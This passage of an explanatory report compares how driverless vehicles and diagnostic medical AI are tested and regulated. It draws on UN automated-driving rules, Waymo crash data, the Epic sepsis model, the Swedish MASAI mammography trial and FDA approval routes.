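If the gap is 25 metres when timing starts, the model driver avoids a collision, so the automated system should too. If the gap is 15 metres, the model driver crashes, so a collision would not by itself count against the system.

Two laboratories that use this model will agree on which collisions were avoidable. But the standard is modest. A manufacturer could meet it with a system that reacts no faster than a person, although a computer that began braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about 12.5 metres.

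The approach is also hard to extend to city streets, where a driverless taxi has to deal with a child stepping out from behind a bus, a cyclist swerving around a pothole and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Regulators would need an agreed driver model for each situation, and drivers' reactions to a police officer are much harder to reduce to a few numbers than their reactions to a cut-in.

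### What goes into a safety case

The UN rules instead require the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe enough. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this taxi poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A hypothetical case for a driverless taxi might include the following.

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
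|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays within its domain | Logs of trips that it ended when snow began | How much snow falls before it notices? |
| It avoids pedestrians at night | 50,000 simulated crossings and 200 on a track | Did any of the pedestrians wear dark clothes? |
| It stops safely if a sensor fails | Track tests with each sensor switched off in turn | What if two fail together? |
| Engineers learn of problems after launch | An audit of the reporting procedure | Who can take the taxis off the road? |

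Excellent results in one row cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, a taxi that never hits a pedestrian is still unsafe if it stops on a railway line when a sensor fails.

Several voluntary documents help manufacturers build such a case. ISO 34502, from 2022, gives a framework for choosing scenarios and using them to evaluate safety. ISO 21448, also from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

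### What the UN rules require

Governments adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have largely the same technical content. Both apply to systems that can do all the driving within a defined domain, whether or not a human must be ready to take over. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety from development through use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft of the technical regulation, reports that this includes regular independent audits, internal and external. The manufacturer must also validate the driving system through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and combine the results in the safety case.

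Manufacturers have to show that their simulations are credible. A late amendment to the technical regulation requires them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026). Manufacturers can check a simulator by repeating a track test in it. If the real car stops one metre short of a dummy but the simulated car stops three metres short, the simulator overestimates the braking. The manufacturer could not then rely on the simulator's results for near misses, which matter most.

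Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. The draft guidance would let them test inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. If the system collides with something during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that the final version fixes it. In September, the experts hoped the UN forum would adopt the guidance in March 2027.

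After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder. But *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment from the engineers' association SAE, found a gap in the reporting rules. If an automated car can't continue driving and stops in an unsafe place, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the event for that reason alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has since agreed to look further at stopping places that contribute to a collision.

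The motoring federation FIA pointed out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a manufacturer can prove that its car drives well without showing that ordinary owners know how to use it safely. This is a problem for systems that hand control back to a human. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for the handover. For example, the car would have to switch off any film it was showing when the handover began, and step up its warnings if the driver did not respond.

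The working group also still has to discuss how large a software update must be to require a new assessment, a practical form of Strigini's point about change. Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a model's mistakes can be hard to reproduce or trace to a cause, so a manufacturer may struggle to provide the root-cause analysis that the draft guidance expects.

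### Who has to follow them

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the treaty procedure, countries have six months to object from the date of the formal notice, 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the vote.

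| Rule | Where it matters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Parties to a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Japan and South Korea | Objection period still open |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada | Adopted, but each country decides whether to put it into its own law |
| GB 44721:2026 | China | Mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |
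| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | EU | Already governs approval of fully automated vehicles |

Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A manufacturer could get one approval and sell in many markets.

The technical regulation carries a weaker obligation. Each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and to notify the UN forum if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" fits that requirement poorly. NHTSA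 is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### The missing pass mark

The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft technical regulation also provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but according to Sidley it contains no numerical performance thresholds. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that both texts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on management, the safety case and monitoring.

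A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would give manufacturers some freedom to define the careful driver. Each would explain its own method, and authorities would not presume that any one approach was better. One company might use a braking model like the one in Regulation 157, while another might use crash statistics for a selected group of drivers. A system could therefore meet one company's definition but fail the other's.

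What counts as "safe enough" could vary with the authority assessing the vehicle and the manufacturer making the case for it. Mutual recognition makes this problem worse, because a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient and then sell the vehicle in stricter countries.

If the tests are fixed, a manufacturer can tune its system to the published list, as with robustness tests. A list suitable for Phoenix would also omit much of what matters in Oslo in January. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to look for the dangers in its own operational design domain, and an authority can challenge weak evidence or demand more tests even if the system has passed every standard one. Companies can still use clear criteria under this approach. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the acceptance criteria it uses to judge whether its system is ready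 for public roads.

This defence is convincing for unusual situations but weaker for common ones. Cut-ins and sudden braking happen almost everywhere, and Regulation 157 shows that governments can agree on numbers for them. A better rule would set minimum results for common scenarios and leave the rest to the safety case. China may be moving in this direction. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's regulation builds on the draft UN text with more detailed provisions. A new UN working group, which holds its first meeting this month, has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

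Near misses could also provide a numerical check, since they are more frequent than crashes. The European Commission presented research in October that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful but far from conclusive, and automated cars may not crash in the same circumstances as people.

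### What driverless crash data show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. This is almost the distance that RAND calculated ten years earlier, though Waymo covered it while carrying paying passengers and changing its technology, not in a test before launch. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

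| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. So small a count is imprecise, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (about 0.6 to 8.8) is less than a sixth of the benchmark. This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than the average human driver would have had on those streets. An earlier peer-reviewed study over 56 million miles found a similar 85% reduction, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

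The data provide much weaker evidence about deaths, which the comparison combines with serious injuries. At the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have caused only about 3 deaths over the same distance.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's researchers limit it to passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways, and adjust it for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. For the injury row, they also assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that assumption, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows aren't corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes the human drivers look safer than they were.

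Location affects the comparison more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. Waymo's estimated advantage therefore depends on how the researchers match human driving to the streets its taxis use.

Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo supplies the mileage and makes the comparison itself, although it publishes the identifiers of its crash reports so that other researchers can check the counts. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. This is consistent with police data, which also omit uninvolved vehicles. But if a Waymo taxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided without touching it, the comparison would miss that crash.

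The overall figures also combine types of crash with very different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes. A regulator who wanted to know whether the taxis brake in ways that following drivers do not expect could not tell from the totals.

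NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies operating automated driving systems to report crashes that meet its criteria, including all those with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. The order also covers some minor crashes that human drivers would often not report to the police. NHTSA amended it for a third time in June 2025, and the release notes from Waymo (2025) list separate data files for reports under the old and new versions.

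But the order requires companies to report crashes, not mileage, so the public cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that does not publish its mileage. Ten crashes could be an excellent record over 50 million miles or a terrible one over 50,000. Requiring every operator to report its mileage would be a simple improvement.

Even with better data, showing that a system is safer than the average driver would not show that it meets the UN standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Kalra and Paddock cite US figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo's margin is so large that its cars might well be safer than sober, attentive drivers too, but cars that were only 20% safer than average might not be.

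## How is a diagnostic AI tested before and after it reaches patients?

A diagnostic AI is software that helps find or identify disease, for example by marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. Developers usually test it on stored cases whose outcome is already known, and some then compare how clinicians perform with and without it. Fewer tools go through a trial in which patients' care depends on the software, and US law allows many to be sold without such a trial. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*.

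### Stating the intended use

Transpara, a program made by ScreenPoint Medical, reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and scores them up to 10, the highest level of suspicion. Software like this could move suspicious mammograms to the front of the queue, mark areas for a radiologist to check, or replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many European screening programmes. If the software misses a cancer when it is only sorting the queue, a radiologist will read that mammogram later, but if it has replaced a radiologist, one fewer person has a chance of noticing the cancer.

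The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the intended use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA distinguishes between testing the model alone and testing the "human-AI team". A tool that sorts the queue may need only tests of the model alone, while tools that help detect or diagnose disease generally need a study of clinicians using them, according to *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

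### The reference standard

To count a diagnostic AI's right and wrong answers, testers need to know which patients really had the disease. They establish this with a reference standard, which FDA defines as the "best available representative truth". For a suspicious mammogram, it is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. But doctors do not take biopsies from women whose mammograms look normal, so testers have to wait to see whether any of them develop cancer.

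The length of that wait can change the result a great deal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7%. In a Swedish trial with about two years of follow-up, pairs of radiologists achieved 73.8%. A second reader helps, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in follow-up, so a buyer would learn very little about the radiologists by comparing the two figures directly. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so 39 months includes the next round, and some of the cancers found then were presumably too small to see on the first mammogram.

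Some conditions can't be confirmed by biopsy, so a panel of doctors decides the diagnosis that the AI's answer is checked against. In its draft, FDA asks how many doctors took part, how qualified they were, how often they disagreed and what information they had. The panel should not see the AI's answer, because the doctors might be inclined to agree with it.

Even an independent panel can make the software look more accurate than it is if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 patients in a test have a disease, and the panel and the AI miss the same 10. The reference standard then lists 90 cases, the AI finds all of them, and its measured sensitivity is 100% instead of 90%. If the AI instead finds all 100, the 10 that the panel missed count as false positives.

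### From stored cases to other hospitals

The next step is to run the model on stored cases that were not used in training. FDA's draft recommends keeping these cases away from the developers and generally taking them from different hospitals than the training cases. Otherwise the model may pass by recognising something irrelevant. For example, if dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a mole they suspect of being cancerous, a model may learn to look for rulers. It would then do well on new photographs from the same clinic and badly on photographs from places where doctors don't use rulers.

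Developers generally need to test a diagnostic AI at more than one hospital. The FDA gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. If the testing includes foreign patients, the agency wants developers to explain how those patients and the medical practice there compare with those in the United States. It also expects confidence intervals and separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment.

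In the British test, Google's system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with the first reader's 43.7%, and a quarter of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, which means about 9 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. This difference counted as acceptable because it was within the study's preset margin of 5 percentage points.

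The system then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. It worked technically, but the data had shifted enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold, the score above which it flags a mammogram. If the sites had used the original threshold for real decisions, the balance between missed cancers and false alarms would have differed from that in the large retrospective test. A silent trial like this is cheap compared with a randomised one, and hospitals have good reason to insist on it before they start using a tool.

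### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in external validation involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had built the model into its electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals were using the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

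At the alert threshold examined, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, with a specificity of 83%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

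Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it leaves each hospital with a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did much worse when tested only on predictions made before doctors had begun to act. A retrospective test can count a warning as a success even if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it no longer helps the patient.

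### Reader studies and the population problem

In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software, often weeks apart so that they forget the images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast imaging specialists, describes one such study of a commercial mammography tool. With the tool, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time hardly changed.

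These figures show whether the tool helped under the conditions of the study. They are a poor guide to how likely a woman with an abnormal result is to have cancer, because reader studies usually include a much higher share of cancers than screening does. Without that higher share, a study with 100 cancers would need 12,500 mammograms, at a typical screening rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, and every radiologist would have to read them all twice.

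The positive predictive value depends heavily on this mix. In the earlier classifier example, it fell from 50% to about 8% when the share of people with the condition fell from 10% to 1%. The table applies the same formula to mammography.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Women with cancer | Share of flagged women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 86% and 79%, as in the reader study | 500 per 1,000 | 80% |
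| 86% and 79%, as in the reader study | 8 per 1,000 | 3% |
| 80.5% and 98.5%, as in the Swedish trial | 8 per 1,000 | 30% |

A screening programme could not operate at the recall rate in the middle row, which would mean recalling over 200 healthy women in every 1,000. Radiologists in real programmes are much more selective, partly because they know that most of the women are healthy and that each recall causes worry and further tests. Readers in a study know that their answers will not harm anyone. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment*, its guidance on software that detects abnormalities in radiology images, has an appendix on possible biases in retrospective reader studies. The difference between readers' results with and without the tool is more likely to carry over to a clinic than either set of results, but even that is uncertain.

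### Simulated cases

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study in which doctors and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases. They started without all the facts and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
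| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is a large advantage. The second row matters more because it does not depend on rare diseases that a generalist might never have seen. The format can replace multiple-choice exams as a test of diagnostic reasoning. It also lets developers compare versions of a system on the same cases, including dangerous ones, with no risk to patients.

A study using simulated patients cannot replace a trial. Simulated patients do not forget to mention a drug, arrive confused or refuse a scan. Cases published in medical journals also involve notable illnesses, so they cannot show how often a system would order needless tests for people with a passing headache. The study also compared the AI with doctors, whereas a hospital would probably have doctors use the AI, and they might ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

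### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for any diagnostic AI probably comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

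| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

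The trial mainly tested whether reading with AI would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported the 12% reduction as an established effect.

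The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Radiologists would have found some of the other six at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. But some might never have caused harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it would still raise the measured sensitivity.

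The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which supports this view. The next screening round should provide a better test. If the AI found cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

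Most of the trial's 44% saving in reading time came from having one radiologist, instead of two, read low-scoring mammograms. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American clinic could not expect to save as much.

### The American routes to market

The FDA does not require a trial like this one for most diagnostic software. How much evidence it requires depends mainly on the risk and whether a similar product already exists.

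| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Typical clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Tests on stored cases, plus a reader study for many detection tools |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under general or special controls | Usually some clinical data, often retrospective |
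| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for that device | Usually a clinical study |

Most AI devices use the FDA's 510(k) route. *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the example of Aorta-CAD, software for chest X-rays. Its maker reported a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 89.6% on 5,000 images. According to Innolitics, the FDA usually also expects a reader study for tools of this type.

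The 510(k) route is weak because it judges a new product by its equivalence to an earlier one. If the first product of its kind had thin evidence, later ones can be cleared on similarly thin evidence. The De Novo route partly solves this, because the FDA can attach special controls that apply to every later product of the same type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 November the FDA issued a final order on software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras. The special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. They are effectively a small sector standard with legal force, although the FDA took almost three years to codify a classification it had first applied in December 2023.

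### Updating a device after approval

A trial's result applies only to the software version that the researchers tested. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the Swedish trial used Transpara 1.7.0. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, but nobody has shown that it would reduce the number of cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss.

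A US manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version (August 2025) keeps these three parts.

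The 2024 text includes invented examples that show where the limits lie.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions | Running on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version directly to patients |
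| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the last example, the manufacturer made the change it had planned but used a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer). It needs a new submission because it did not follow the plan's protocol and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule seems sensible because a different reference standard can change a model's measured accuracy even if the model stays the same.

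If a plan compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity each time, a device that started at 90% could fall to 80% after five updates without violating the plan. In FDA's example of the intensive care alarm, the manufacturer must compare each new version with the original device, which prevents this gradual decline. A competitor that claims equivalence must likewise compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

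### The European route

In the EU, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so a notified body must assess it before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies as well as its own, and continue to collect clinical data after the product goes on sale.

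The EU has no direct equivalent of the 510(k) comparison, so in principle a manufacturer has to justify its own product's benefit. Outsiders find the result harder to check than in the US, because the FDA publishes a summary for each cleared device, while the EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also treats AI in devices that need assessment by a notified body as high-risk, and the resulting duties are now due to begin in August 2028. The Act has its own version of a change control plan, under which changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

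### Checklists and technical standards

Researchers have written reporting checklists for different stages of testing. TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI adapt or add to older medical guidelines, and journals can ask authors to follow them.

| Checklist | Year | Type of study | Example of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | Whether the data and code are available |
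| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy | How they divided the data for training and testing |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early use with real patients | How clinicians used the tool's advice |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trial | Which version of the software they tested |

A checklist covers what a paper reports, not how well the product must perform. Researchers could test a bad model on 50 patients from one hospital, report this honestly and satisfy every item. The checklists are useful because readers can then see the problem. If Epic had published a full TRIPOD-style report of its sepsis model, hospitals could have asked about the role of antibiotic orders before switching it on.

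Technical standards cover more of the manufacturer's work. Since February 2026, US quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard. The FDA's draft also recommends a guide to applying ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. The International Electrotechnical Commission has been developing IEC 63450, on testing medical devices that use machine learning, and IEC 63521, on the process for evaluating their performance.

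### Missing subgroup results

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some patients, so the FDA asks for subgroup analysis in its draft guidance. Public documents seldom include it. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Some manufacturers may have sent this information to the FDA privately, but hospitals cannot use it when choosing a product.

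Small samples make the problem worse. If a test set includes 40 Black women with cancer and the tool finds 36 of the cancers, its sensitivity for that group is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 99%. A manufacturer could report this result and still not know whether the tool works less well for these women. The only remedy is to collect more cases from such groups before debating which measure of fairness to apply.

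### Monitoring and malfunction reports

Once a tool for reading mammograms is in use, a hospital can quickly spot a change in how many it flags by counting them each week. If the share jumps from 10% to 15% after the hospital installs a new scanner, the software probably needs recalibrating. A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to notice because the missed cancers may not appear for a year or two.

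US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) identified 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, with a handful of devices accounting for most of the reports. This is probably because the reporting system misses most of the devices' errors, though it could also mean that most of the devices are very safe. Reporting rules work well for obvious failures, such as a pump stopping, but a diagnostic tool can make errors while working as specified. A tool with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so a radiologist who learns of a missed cancer may see nothing to report. In its guidance on change control plans, FDA asks manufacturers how they will track diagnostic errors that fall short of an adverse event, but guidance is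 not binding, so they do not have to answer.

This gap matters for the FDA's next decisions. In October the agency made finalising the January 2025 draft and drafting guidance on generative AI priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, it had put the January draft on its lower-priority list. Its August discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026) has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

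Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so a fixed test before sale captures less of their behaviour. The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the FDA already has a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

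The exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring can detect harm. Malfunction reports alone would not be enough, so the FDA could require companies to follow a random sample of patients, including those the software cleared, until their true diagnosis is known. This would be slow and expensive, but it is the only way to count the cases that everyone missed.

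## Why can one testing regime not serve every sector?

A driverless taxi and a program that reads mammograms may use similar models to interpret images, but a regulator who swapped their tests would learn little about either. The taxi rarely hurts anyone, its crashes are obvious, and its movements determine what its cameras record next. The mammogram program regularly makes mistakes, which often go unnoticed, and it doesn't affect the image it is reading. Differences like these explain much of how each field tests AI, and they predict fairly well how aviation and banking test it.

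### Driving and diagnostics, feature by feature

| Feature | Driverless taxi | Mammogram software | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | A mile driven | A woman screened | Crashes per mile for taxis, errors per patient for the software |
| Rarity of serious harm | About 1 death per 100 million miles | About 8 cancers per 1,000 women, some of them missed | Rules out counting deaths before launch; allows trials that count missed cancers |
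| When an error comes to light | Usually at once | After months or years, or never | Crash reports are useful; missed cancers require long follow-up |
| Human between output and harm | None | Usually a radiologist | Taxis need tests without a driver; the software needs tests with radiologists |
| Effect of output on the next input | Large | None for a single image | Rules out relying on recordings for taxis; allows stored cases for the software |
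| Comparison | A competent and careful driver | The true diagnosis, and radiologists without the software | Taxis need a driver model or crash benchmark; the software needs a reference standard |
| Consent | Passengers can agree, but not other road users | Researchers can ask each patient | Simulation and tracks come first for taxis; clinical trials are possible for the software |
| Updates | Old miles may not count for a new version | Developers can re-run old cases, but trial results lag behind | Both need repeat tests after each significant change |

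The biggest difference between sectors is how rare the harmful events are, because the precision of a trial depends on how many events it records. The Swedish mammography trial recorded about 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women. At the US death rate, it would take about 16 billion miles of human driving to record 175 deaths, though the two harms are not equivalent.

Suppose a regulator copied the Swedish design and passed a driving system if a trial could rule out a 20% increase in deaths. If the system were exactly as safe as human drivers, a trial with an 80% chance of success would need roughly

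2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 470 deaths

in each group, where 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. That is about 43 billion miles per group.

Engineers cannot test a driving system just by replaying recordings, because the system's actions affect its next input. Suppose a fault moves the car 5 centimetres to the left every second. Engineers play the system a recording from a human-driven car and check where it would steer at each moment. The error never builds up, because each new image comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the car would be a metre off course after 20 seconds. A recording is also of little use after the point where the system would have braked and the human did not, because it does not show how the driver behind would have responded. A simulator therefore has to let other road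 users react to what the system does.

A mammogram is already complete when the software reads it, so stored cases are a fair test of the software alone. A hospital can also run the software on new patients' mammograms without using the results in their care. A car company can similarly have its system calculate what it would do while a person drives, but, as with a recording, this can't show what would happen next if the system were driving.

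Some medical software is more like a car in this respect. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct alert will look false in the hospital's records. If 100 alerts are correct and treatment prevents 40 of the cases, a simple count will show only 60 correct alerts.

The role of humans also varies within each field. A motorway system that hands control back to its driver needs tests with ordinary drivers, much as software that helps radiologists read mammograms needs tests with radiologists. If software cleared mammograms without a radiologist, tests of the software alone would matter far more. A regulator should therefore consider the role humans play in using each product, not just the product's sector.

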